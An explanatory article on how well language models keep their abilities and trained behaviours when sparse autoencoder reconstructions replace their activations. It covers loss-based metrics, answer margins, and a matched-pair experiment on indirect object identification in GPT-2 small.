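# Which abilities and behaviors language models keep when they run on dictionary reconstructions

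## What does it mean to run a language model on a dictionary reconstruction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while turning text into a prediction. The SAE approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, which researchers hope people can interpret one by one. The full set of features is called a dictionary, and the sum is called a reconstruction.

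One way to judge a dictionary is to replace a running model's real activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and see how well the model still works. Most published tests like this measure only how much worse the model predicts text on average, and the difference is usually small. Other tests are needed to show whether the model still answers questions, recalls facts or refuses harmful requests.

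### The model and its loss

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every position, a probability for each token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then applies a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at that position. The sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns this sum into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function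 turns the scores into probabilities.

Layers pass their results to later layers only through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. Replacing the stream at every position after layer 12 therefore replaces everything the remaining layers receive about the text.

Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over positions, and its unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 13.5%, and a loss of 3 nats means it is about 5%.

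### From activation to reconstruction

Researchers turned to dictionaries because single neurons are hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This works because only a few concepts are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find those directions.

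It works in two steps. Let x be the activation, with n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a bias, and sets every negative result to zero:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

The result f is the sparse code. It has one entry per feature, many more than n in all, and most entries are zero. The decoder then adds up the active features, each scaled by its entry in the code:

x̂ = Df + b

The columns of D are the feature directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The error term, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction misses. L0 is the average number of non-zero entries in f per token. For example, the dictionaries released in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for Google's open Gemma 3 models have from about 16,000 to about a million features, with target L0 values between 10 and 150.

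Training has to balance two aims. In the baseline version that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, the quantity to minimize is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first part is the squared error. The second is the sum of the code's entries, which stands in for the number of nonzero entries because a count has no useful gradient. A larger λ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. The penalty also tends to make the reconstruction too small. Suppose there is one feature, its true activation is 1, and λ is 1. Then (1 − f)² + f is smallest at f = ½, so the reconstruction is half the size it should be, even though f = 1 would make it perfect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this shrinkage, and later designs try to avoid it. The TopK design, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour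 and colleagues, 2024), drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code. The JumpReLU design in Gemma Scope 2 zeroes every entry below a learned threshold and penalizes the count itself.

None of these objectives includes the language model's predictions. The SAE learns to copy activations, and squared error counts equally large misses the same in every direction, whether or not later layers depend on that direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction holds 99.9% of the variance of the activations in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. Their dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. When they handled the dominant direction separately, the variance explained rose only to 99.98%, but the damage to the model's predictions fell by 44%.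 Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to what the model can use, which is a good reason to test reconstructions inside the model.

### One splice, step by step

Suppose the dictionary reconstructs the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model and one of the two that *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used to benchmark SAEs. The tester feeds in a text and lets the model run normally up to layer 12, where each token has an activation x. The tester encodes x with the dictionary, decodes the result to get x̂, and replaces x with x̂. The remaining layers then run on x̂ with their weights unchanged and produce next-token probabilities. This procedure is called a splice, and the model with the reconstruction in place is called the spliced model.

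The tester leaves out the error term, because adding it back would make the sum x̂ + e exactly x, and the model's behavior would not change. Some experiments do add it back, for another purpose. In several of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues compute the error term, edit a few features in the code, decode, and then restore the error, so that the edit is the only change. Such experiments show what the edited features do, but not whether the model could work with the features alone.

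Several choices decide whether two splicing results are comparable.

The damage depends partly on where the reconstruction is spliced in. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at three sites in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream). Splices into the residual stream consistently did more damage, although the share of variance left unexplained was about the same at all three sites. This is what one would expect, because the residual stream is a running total, and a splice at an MLP output distorts only one contribution to it.

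The number of dictionaries also matters. When a model runs with two or more, each one after the first receives activations that an earlier splice has altered, although it was trained on unaltered ones.

The choice of token positions is easier to overlook. Transformers often produce enormous activations at the first token of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the leading direction accounted for 97% of the variance with the first position included and 3% without it. Karvonen and colleagues mask beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens because some dictionaries were not trained on them. McDougall and colleagues leave special tokens out of their averages. But a token left out of the average may still have its activation replaced, and if the splice covers the first token, attention can carry a bad reconstruction from there to every later position.

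The test text also differs between studies. Karvonen and colleagues measured loss on 128-token stretches of web text, while McDougall and colleagues used 1,024-token stretches of the kind of text that Gemma 3 trained on. A test on 128-token stretches cannot show whether the reconstruction damages the model's ability to use text from more than 128 tokens back.

Finally, the tester can score the model's predictions on a given text or have the model generate its own. On a given text, the model receives the true preceding tokens at every position, even if it would have predicted them wrongly. When it generates its own answer, each token it picks becomes part of its input, so one mistake can lead to another. All the loss figures below come from scoring the model on given texts.

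### Loss gap, loss recovered and output KL

Write O for the original model's loss, S for the spliced model's loss, and Z for the loss after ablation, that is, with the activation set to zero. The simplest measure is

loss gap = S − O

Delisle and Tan report it for nine models, each with one dictionary at the middle layer and 64 active features per token. The table shows six of them, and its last column converts the gap into the drop in the geometric mean probability of the correct token.

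| Model | Original loss (nats) | Loss gap (nats) | Drop in probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 7.7% |
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 8.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 10.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 10.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 21.2% |

These numbers are small, though somewhat larger for Pythia-6.9B. The conditions were favorable because the test text came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles used to train the dictionaries.

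A gap in nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers put it on a scale that runs from the ablated model to the original:

loss recovered = 1 − (S − O) / (Z − O)

Karvonen and colleagues write the same quantity as a single fraction, equal to (Z − S) / (Z − O). According to *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a value of 1 means the spliced model matches the original, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros, and a negative value means it is worse.

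Loss recovered can be misleadingly high because it divides the loss added by the splice by the loss added by ablation, which can be very large. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 with the splice and to 13 with the residual stream set to zero. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or just over 90%, even though the splice has cut the probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 5%, a drop of almost two thirds. At 13 nats, the ablated model gives the correct token a probability of about one in 440,000, which is worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. The score also depends on the type of ablation. If the tester had used the average activation instead of zeros, and the loss had then been 7 nats, the same splice would have scored 80%.

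Gao and colleagues at OpenAI spliced a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 and got 98.2% on the zero-ablation scale. They thought this score made the reconstruction look better than it was, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They proposed measuring how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the spliced model's loss, which came to 10% of what GPT-4 had used. This measure is more informative, but it requires a trustworthy curve of loss against compute for the model family, which outsiders seldom have. For most purposes, it is safer to report the loss gap next to the original loss.

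The third measure compares the two models' predictions directly. Let p(v) be the original model's probability for token v at some position and q(v) the spliced model's. Then

output KL = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the tester averages the result over positions. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence.) The loss gap depends only on the token that happened to come next in the text, whereas output KL registers a change anywhere in the distribution. Suppose the original model gives three candidates 50%, 30% and 20%, and the splice swaps the last two. If the first candidate is the one in the text, the loss does not change at all, but the KL is about 0.04 nats. At a single position the loss can also fall by luck, so that gains offset harms in the average; KL is never negative. The two measures are close relatives all the same. On text sampled from the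 original model itself, the expected loss gap is exactly the output KL.

### Predicting text, doing a task, behaving as trained

All three measures test whether the spliced model predicts text as well as the original model. Someone who wants to use a dictionary to explain how a model answers exam questions, or why it refuses a request for a weapon recipe, also needs to know whether the spliced model can still do the task and whether it still behaves as its developers trained it to, for instance by refusing. A model could plausibly do well on one of prediction, task ability and trained behavior but badly on another, because an average over all tokens gives little weight to the few that determine an answer or a refusal.

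Existing benchmarks don't settle which abilities a model keeps when it runs on reconstructions. Only one of SAEBench's eight metrics, loss recovered, measures how faithfully a dictionary preserves the model's behavior. The other seven assess the features or edits to them. Karvonen and colleagues, who created SAEBench, consider the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, and McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of quality.

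For tasks with a score, the natural measure is retention, the share of the original model's above-chance score that survives the splice. With c for the score that guessing would earn,

retention = (spliced score − c) / (original score − c)

Subtracting chance can change the ratio substantially. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%. If the original model gets 65% right and the spliced model 45%, the raw ratio is 69%, but retention is 20/40, or 50%, so the spliced model has lost half of the original's performance above chance. Retention can exceed 1 if the splice improves the score. It means little when the original model scores close to chance, because the denominator is then mostly noise. Retention also compares only total scores, so two models with equal scores may still disagree on many individual questions.

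The same formula fits trained behaviors such as refusal less well. A model doesn't refuse requests by guessing, so a tester can set c to zero and compare refusal rates. But a spliced model that answers every prompt with the same apology would then appear to retain refusal perfectly, so the tester also has to give it harmless requests and read its responses.

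## Why can a small average loss gap hide a lost ability?

The loss gap averages over every token of a test text, while an ability such as recalling a date may depend on only a few of those tokens. Loss also changes whenever the probability of the correct token changes, but the model's answer changes only when a different token becomes the most likely one. A spliced model can therefore fail at a task despite a small loss gap, or still answer correctly despite a large one.

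### Heavy losses on a few tokens

Suppose the splice raises the loss by 0.01 nats on 990 tokens of a 1,000-token text and by 3 nats on the other ten. The average loss gap is then (9.9 + 30) / 1,000, or about 0.04 nats, half of what Delisle and Tan measured for Gemma-2-9B. But a 3-nat increase divides the correct token's probability by about 20, so a probability of 0.9 in the original model falls to about 0.045 in the spliced one. If the ten tokens are the names and numbers that answer questions about the text, the spliced model can no longer answer them. In a text ten times as long with the same ten bad tokens, the gap would be only 0.013 nats.

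In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme case of a low average loss hiding a mistake, for a broad class of transformers. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies one endless string with complete confidence at every length, then there are other, ever longer strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero. Changing one digit in a long input barely changes the model's predictions, so the model keeps predicting the old string. It gets the changed digit wrong, but averaging divides the loss from that mistake by the length of the string. The same trend appeared, with some noise, when they asked Gemma 3 4B to copy a row of zeros and then a row of zeros ending in a one. The theorem compares two inputs to one model, whereas a splicing test compares two models on one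 input, but the averaging works the same way.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), several studies of ordinary language models found that perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) did not match how well different models understood long texts. A measure called LongPPL, which scores only the tokens that depend on the context, did match. However, the survey also reports that when researchers adapted a single model, LLaMA2-7B, to long texts by several methods, perplexity tracked task performance well across the resulting versions. A spliced model is also a version of a single model, so its average loss may not always hide a lost ability.

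*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compares reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random errors of the same length. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more, and the excess appeared across the whole distribution of tokens, not just in a few outliers. Still, many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random error at the same position, while many others did far more. The damage from a real splice is therefore broader than in the ten-token example, but still very uneven. The post found no link between a token's frequency and the excess.

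A rare concept differs from a rare token because it may appear in ordinary words. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) gives the chance that a feature never appears in a dictionary's training data as (1 − p)^U, where p is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active and U is the number of independent training samples. For a feature active on one token in a million, that is 37% with a million samples and about 0.005% with ten million. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, so its training data must have included all but the rarest features. But the training objective is also an average over tokens, so a feature active on one token in a million contributes about a millionth as much to it as an equally strong feature that is always active. Using one of the dictionary's directions for the rare feature therefore does little to improve the objective.

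### What an average can guarantee

Output KL does put a limit on hidden damage, because it is never negative at any position. Suppose the tokens that matter for a task make up a fraction f of the test text. Then

overall mean KL = f × (mean KL on the task) + (1 − f) × (mean KL elsewhere)

The last term cannot be negative, so the mean KL on the task is at most the overall mean divided by f. If the overall mean is 0.05 nats and the task makes up 1% of the text, the limit is 5 nats. A limit this high guarantees almost nothing. If the original model was practically certain of each answer, the spliced model could give that answer a probability of only 0.7% and still be within the limit.

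One can also work out how many answers such a limit protects. Suppose the original model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and a single rival 0.1. The smallest change that lets the rival catch up puts both at 0.5, and its KL is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

If the remaining 0.1 is divided among several rivals, it takes an even larger KL for one of them to catch up. Every changed answer of this kind therefore adds at least 0.37 nats to the total KL. If the mean KL is 0.05 nats on the answer tokens alone, at most 0.05/0.37, or about 14%, of the answers can have changed. If it is 0.05 nats over a text in which only 1% of the tokens are answers, all of them can have changed. To guarantee that nine in ten answers stay the same, the mean over that text would have to be below 0.0004 nats. How much a mean KL guarantees therefore depends on which tokens the tester averages over.

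The loss gap doesn't give even this much, because the spliced model can predict some tokens better than the original did. Suppose again that the loss rises by 3 nats on each of ten tokens, but that it falls by 0.03 nats on each of the other 990. The loss gap is then 0.0003 nats, although the ten answers are as badly damaged as before.

Increases and decreases in loss on many tokens can cancel out in the average. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained small additions to a language model's weights so that it would work better with a dictionary spliced in. The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 37% of tokens. Most of the changes, in both directions, were between about 0.01 and 1 nat. They compared the spliced model before and after the adaptation, so the result does not show how many tokens an ordinary splice improves.

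### When an error changes the answer

A logit is the score a model gives a token before the softmax. An answer's margin is its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In one common test, a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". For GPT-2 small, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an average logit difference of 3.55 between the right and wrong names, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

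A splice replaces the activation x with x̂ = x − e, where e is the error term. Let m(x) be the margin and g its gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each number in x. To a first approximation,

m(x̂) ≈ m(x) − g · e

The rival scores higher than the answer when g · e is larger than m(x). If the splice covers several positions, each position has its own g · e, and their sum must be larger than m(x).

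The formula shows that an error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. An error at right angles to g does not change the margin, while an equally long error along g does the most damage possible. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) considers the last step of a network, where a matrix turns the hidden state into logits. If the matrix multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, equal errors in the two directions contribute to the squared logit error in a ratio of 10,000 to 1. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even two dictionaries with the same squared error and the same L0 can differ in what a linear readout recovers from them.

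In GPT-2 small, the errors of real dictionaries pointed in relatively harmful directions. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* found that residual-stream reconstructions changed the model's output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as random errors of equal length. Shrinkage was not the cause, because rescaling the original activations to the length of their reconstructions barely changed the predictions. Random errors may be an undemanding comparison, since many of them fall in directions the model ignores, but that would only confirm that an error's direction affects how much harm it does.

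The formula is less reliable for predicting individual flips. Researchers use the same approximation, called attribution patching, to estimate quickly what replacing an activation would do. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found it generally quite good for dictionary features and error terms, though it sometimes underestimated their effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were on average about double the true size. However, that test swapped in activations from altered prompts, which may be much larger changes than a reconstruction error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the failure to the next term of the expansion, which grows with the square of the change. Running the spliced model is therefore a better test than the formula when the reconstruction error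 is large.

Answers with narrow margins are the first to change. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the runner-up 0.38. The margin is 0.05 nats, and a splice that swaps the two probabilities makes the answer wrong while raising the loss by only 0.05 nats. Now take a question with four options, where the model gives the right one 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The margin is 4.6 nats. A splice that reduces it by 4 leaves the right option at about 0.37 and the others at about 0.21 each. The loss on that token has risen by 0.96 nats, four times the largest gap in Delisle and Tan's table, but the answer is still right if the model always picks the likeliest option. If the model sampled its answers, it would now be wrong more often than right.

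The best evidence that margins work this way comes from compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits and so slightly disturbs its computations. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) examined Llama-2-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that compression mostly changed answers where the best and second-best options had been close. Correct answers had wider margins on average than wrong ones and changed less often. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which shrinks a small decision-making model in several ways, the original margin separated changed from unchanged decisions with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same compression changed more decisions in public data sets, where 59% of items had a margin below one, than in the model's own family of tasks, where 4% did.

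Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turned this into a formula. They studied reward models, which score two answers and prefer the one with the higher score. If compression adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the difference m between the scores, and the noise follows a normal distribution, then

probability of a changed decision = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% at a margin of zero, 16% at one σ and 2.3% at two. In 30 combinations of model and compression method, between 89% and 100% of the changed decisions had margins below two σ. Larger models had fewer decisions in that range. In one family the share fell from 24.9% to 7.0% as the models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and with one of the methods the share of changed decisions fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

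These results carry over to dictionaries only in part, because a reconstruction error isn't random noise. A wide margin protects an answer against small, scattered errors, but much less against the loss of a feature the answer depends on. If a dictionary lacks a feature that contributes 4 logits to the right answer, the splice will remove those 4 logits every time, which is enough to overturn a margin of 3.55. The normal curve also predicted too few changes in one of Shewale and colleagues' own tests, which used language models as judges. For one compressed judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did, because decisions with margins of three to five σ changed as well.

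Accuracy can also hide changes, because gains and losses cancel out. One of the reward models scored 88.41% before compression and 88.38% after it, yet 119 of its 2,985 decisions had changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. Testers should therefore also report agreement, the share of inputs on which the original and compressed models give the same answer.

### The loss gap as lost training compute

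Even when the added loss is spread evenly across tokens, a gap that looks small in nats can mean a large loss of ability. One of the residual-stream dictionaries in *Sparse Feature Circuits* recovered 95% of the loss, but its loss gap was 0.58 nats, enough to cut the probability of the correct token by 44%. Converting such a gap into training compute, as Gao and colleagues proposed, makes its size easier to judge.

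The 2024 estimate for GPT-4 was 10% of the original compute, and it applies to a single splice five sixths of the way through the model. Informal guesses for other dictionaries ranged from about 10% down to 1% or less.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) provide a newer conversion in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into thousands of simple pieces, rather than splicing in an activation dictionary, and trained a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each token. They then found the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the model rebuilt from the pieces. This conversion works the same way for any damaged model.

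| Pieces in use | Loss (nats) | Loss gap (nats) | Training compute with equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

A gap of 0.13 nats, in the range that Delisle and Tan found for ordinary dictionaries, corresponds to losing almost three quarters of the training. A gap of just 0.01 nats corresponds to losing 18%. Late in training, a model needs a lot of compute for each small improvement in loss, presumably because it has already learned the common patterns and is now learning things that matter on few tokens. If so, the last few hundredths of a nat take so much compute for the same reason that losing a rare ability barely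 changes the average loss.

The usual objection to converting a loss gap into a percentage of training compute is that the conversion depends on a curve that is hard to fit. If doubling the compute lowers a model's loss by 0.05 nats, a gap of 0.1 nats equals two doublings, and the spliced model matches one trained with 25% of the compute. If doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 0.03 nats, the same gap equals more than three doublings, and the figure is about 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues avoided the fitting by using the model's own training curve. However, a model halfway through its training usually has a higher loss than one whose whole training was half as long, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end. The two methods can thus give different percentages for the same gap. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that comparing percentages between models assumes that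 both models used their compute with similar efficiency. They note that few papers report the measure, and the only other figure they knew of was the one for GPT-4. The percentages show that a small loss gap can equal a large reduction in training compute, but they aren't reliable enough to rank dictionaries from different models.

A more basic problem is that "as good as a model trained with 10% of the compute" refers only to loss, and the spliced GPT-4 may not have that smaller model's abilities. There is some support for inferring abilities from loss when models reach that loss by ordinary training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes what it calls the perplexity-capability correspondence, in which models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. When the training texts differ, a model with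 low perplexity may still be poor at learning from examples in its prompt, according to a finding cited in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024).

Trained models with equal loss can also differ in ability. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models with equal loss on three artificial data sets and found that the larger ones did better on later tasks, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0%. How a model was trained also mattered. The tests used a simple classifier trained on the models' internal representations, so they are weaker evidence about models that answer prompts directly.

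A spliced model is further from the rule than any of these, because it did not reach its loss by training. A model that stops training early lacks what it would have learned next. Models tend to learn common and easy things first, so those with the same data and the same loss may well lack similar things. What a spliced model lacks depends on the errors of its dictionary, which was trained only to reconstruct activations. GPT-4 with its dictionary could have kept abilities that no model trained with a tenth of the compute would have had, and lost others that such a model would have learned early.

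## Have dictionaries with equal average scores been seen to differ on a task?

Yes, one careful experiment found a small difference. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Aniket Deshpande compared pairs of dictionaries for GPT-2 small that had nearly the same reconstruction error, sparsity and output KL. The model's accuracy on a simple task was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with one dictionary of each pair spliced in than with the other.

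### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the sentence-completion test with Mary and John mentioned earlier, under the name indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. The model has to find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other.

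Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this. Some of its attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) detect that John has already appeared. Others use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to John. A last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the end of the prompt. The main name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of the model's 12 layers, which are numbered from 0. If a splice replaces the residual stream after layer 8, these heads have to find and copy the name from reconstructions.

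Testers score the task by accuracy, which is the share of prompts the model completes correctly, and by logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged over prompts. On 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts. But the right name's average probability was only 49%, so on some prompts another word may well have been more likely than either name.

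IOI accuracy depends on whether the right name must score higher than only the other name or than every other word in the vocabulary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one on about 99% of their prompts, but above every other word on only about 91%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own prompts. A spliced model's IOI accuracy therefore means little without the original model's accuracy on the same prompts, under the same rule.

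### Equal errors, different readouts

Deshpande's proof about linear readouts, from the previous section, is based on a small two-dimensional example. A linear readout predicts some quantity, such as whether the current name is John, using a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation.

Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary A reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and dictionary B reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both dictionaries have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one active feature per token.

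Now fit a readout that should give 1 for one of the tokens and 0 for the other. Deshpande uses ridge regression, which looks for the weights w that minimize the mean squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ‖w‖², on large weights. If the token that should give 1 has an activation of length t, the fitted readout's prediction for it is

κ(t) = t² / (t² + 2λ)

With λ = 0.5, this is 0.5 for t = 1 and 0.69 for t = 1.5.

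| Activations used | Prediction of the readout for token 1 | Prediction of the readout for token 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dictionary A | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Dictionary B | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Dictionary A changes the readout for token 1 and leaves the readout for token 2 unchanged, and dictionary B does the opposite. Even the average change over all possible readouts is the same for both. Someone who needs only one of the two readouts should prefer one dictionary, but could not tell which from any of these averages. Deshpande proves that such a pair exists for every positive λ. The proof shows only that such pairs are possible, not how often they arise in real models.

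Deshpande then built a training objective that takes readouts into account. It keeps the squared error and adds a term for how much the predictions of randomly chosen readouts change when one fits them to the reconstruction instead of the original activation. The two terms value directions differently. Squared error charges for a missing direction in proportion to s, the direction's total squared size over the tokens. The readout term charges

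(s / (s + c))²

where c depends on the ridge penalty. If c is 1, a direction with s = 1 costs 0.25 and a direction with s = 99 costs 0.98. Squared error treats the larger direction as 99 times as important, whereas the readout term treats it as only about four times as important.

Deshpande proves that if the only restriction were on the number of directions, both objectives would keep the same ones, because both still penalize losing a larger direction more. A sparse code works under a more complicated restriction, where the two objectives can keep different directions. They can also differ if the trainer gives more weight to the readouts of a particular task. In an experiment on artificial data, Deshpande gave more weight to a family of readouts that depended on weak features. Their typical distortion fell by 25%, and the squared error did not rise.

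### Refitted readouts and frozen layers

Reconstruction errors affect a readout trained on the reconstruction less than they affect the language model, because the model's later layers are frozen with weights that suit the original activations.

Suppose the first number of an activation is large when the answer is Mary and the second is large when it is John. A reconstruction that swaps the two numbers loses no information. A readout refitted to the reconstruction would predict as well as before, with its two weights swapped. But the model's frozen layers would still treat a large second number as John, so the model would answer John when the answer is Mary.

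Deshpande proves more generally that refitted readouts are exactly as good as the originals whenever the reconstruction is a rotation or reflection of the activations. But a rotation can change the coordinates that the frozen layers rely on. The training objective therefore still includes the squared error, which ties the reconstruction to the original coordinates. Success with refitted readouts also does not show that the spliced model will work, so Deshpande tested the frozen model separately.

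### Three matched pairs in GPT-2 small

In the main experiment, Deshpande trained three pairs of dictionaries on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small. Each dictionary had 16,384 features and a target of 32 active features per token. One dictionary in each pair was trained to minimize squared error alone (the standard dictionary), and the other to minimize squared error plus the readout term (the readout-trained dictionary). Both dictionaries in a pair started from the same random weights and were trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order. For the readout term, Deshpande chose the smallest weight that had cut readout distortion by at least 10% in earlier trials while raising squared error by no more than 1%.

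On new text, the readout-trained dictionaries had 10.6% to 11.4% less readout distortion than their partners. Their squared error was slightly lower too, and the number of active features was about the same.

For the frozen-model test, Deshpande spliced each dictionary into GPT-2 small and ran the model on 2,048 stretches of web text, each 256 tokens long. Deshpande had decided beforehand to count the readout-trained dictionary as no worse than its standard partner if the top of the 95% interval for the ratio of their output KLs was below 1.01. All three pairs passed. The spliced models then completed 2,048 IOI prompts, of which the original model got 99.66% right. In the table, each ratio is the readout-trained dictionary's figure divided by the standard one's, and each difference is the readout-trained dictionary's figure minus the standard one's.

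| Pair | Squared error ratio | Output KL ratio | IOI accuracy difference in points (95% interval) | Difference in logit-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9975 | 0.9905 | −2.39 (−3.22 to −1.61) | +0.121 |
| 2 | 0.9967 | 0.9744 | −0.88 (−1.56 to −0.20) | +0.076 |
| 3 | 0.9988 | 0.9777 | −1.51 (−2.20 to −0.88) | +0.109 |

In every pair, the readout-trained dictionary had slightly better average squared error and output KL but lower accuracy on IOI. These dictionaries also moved the logit difference further from its original value (last column).

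The effect is small. Out of 2,048 prompts, one spliced model got 18 to 49 fewer right than the other. The baseline of 99.66% suggests that an answer counted as correct if the model scored the right name above the wrong one, in which case guessing would score 50%. The differences would then be 2% to 5% of the original model's above-chance score. The extra error in the logit difference is also small, at 2% to 3% of the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured. These figures compare two spliced models, so they don't show how much either lost relative to GPT-2 small. They also come from one layer of one small model, on one task with a fixed sentence pattern.

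The 95% intervals, which come from resampling the prompts, all exclude zero, so these particular dictionaries are unlikely to differ only because of the prompts Deshpande happened to use. This is enough to show that dictionaries with nearly equal average scores can differ on a task. It is much less certain that the readout term generally harms IOI. If training with either objective were equally likely to produce the better dictionary for IOI, all three pairs would still favor the same objective a quarter of the time. A useful control would be to compare several standard dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights. If those also differed by a point or two on IOI, the readout term might not be responsible. The case against relying on averages would then be stronger, because chance variation in training would be enough to change task accuracy.

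The comparison also changes both the measure and the text, because Deshpande measured output KL on web text and accuracy on IOI prompts. The readout-trained dictionaries may have a higher output KL on IOI prompts, with too few sentences of that kind in the web text to raise the average much. If so, the problem would be the choice of text to average over, as in the previous section's examples, rather than KL as a measure.

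The average scores may still carry some information about the task. Across the three pairs, the larger the improvement in output KL, the smaller the loss on IOI. With only three pairs, though, chance alone would produce this ordering one time in six.

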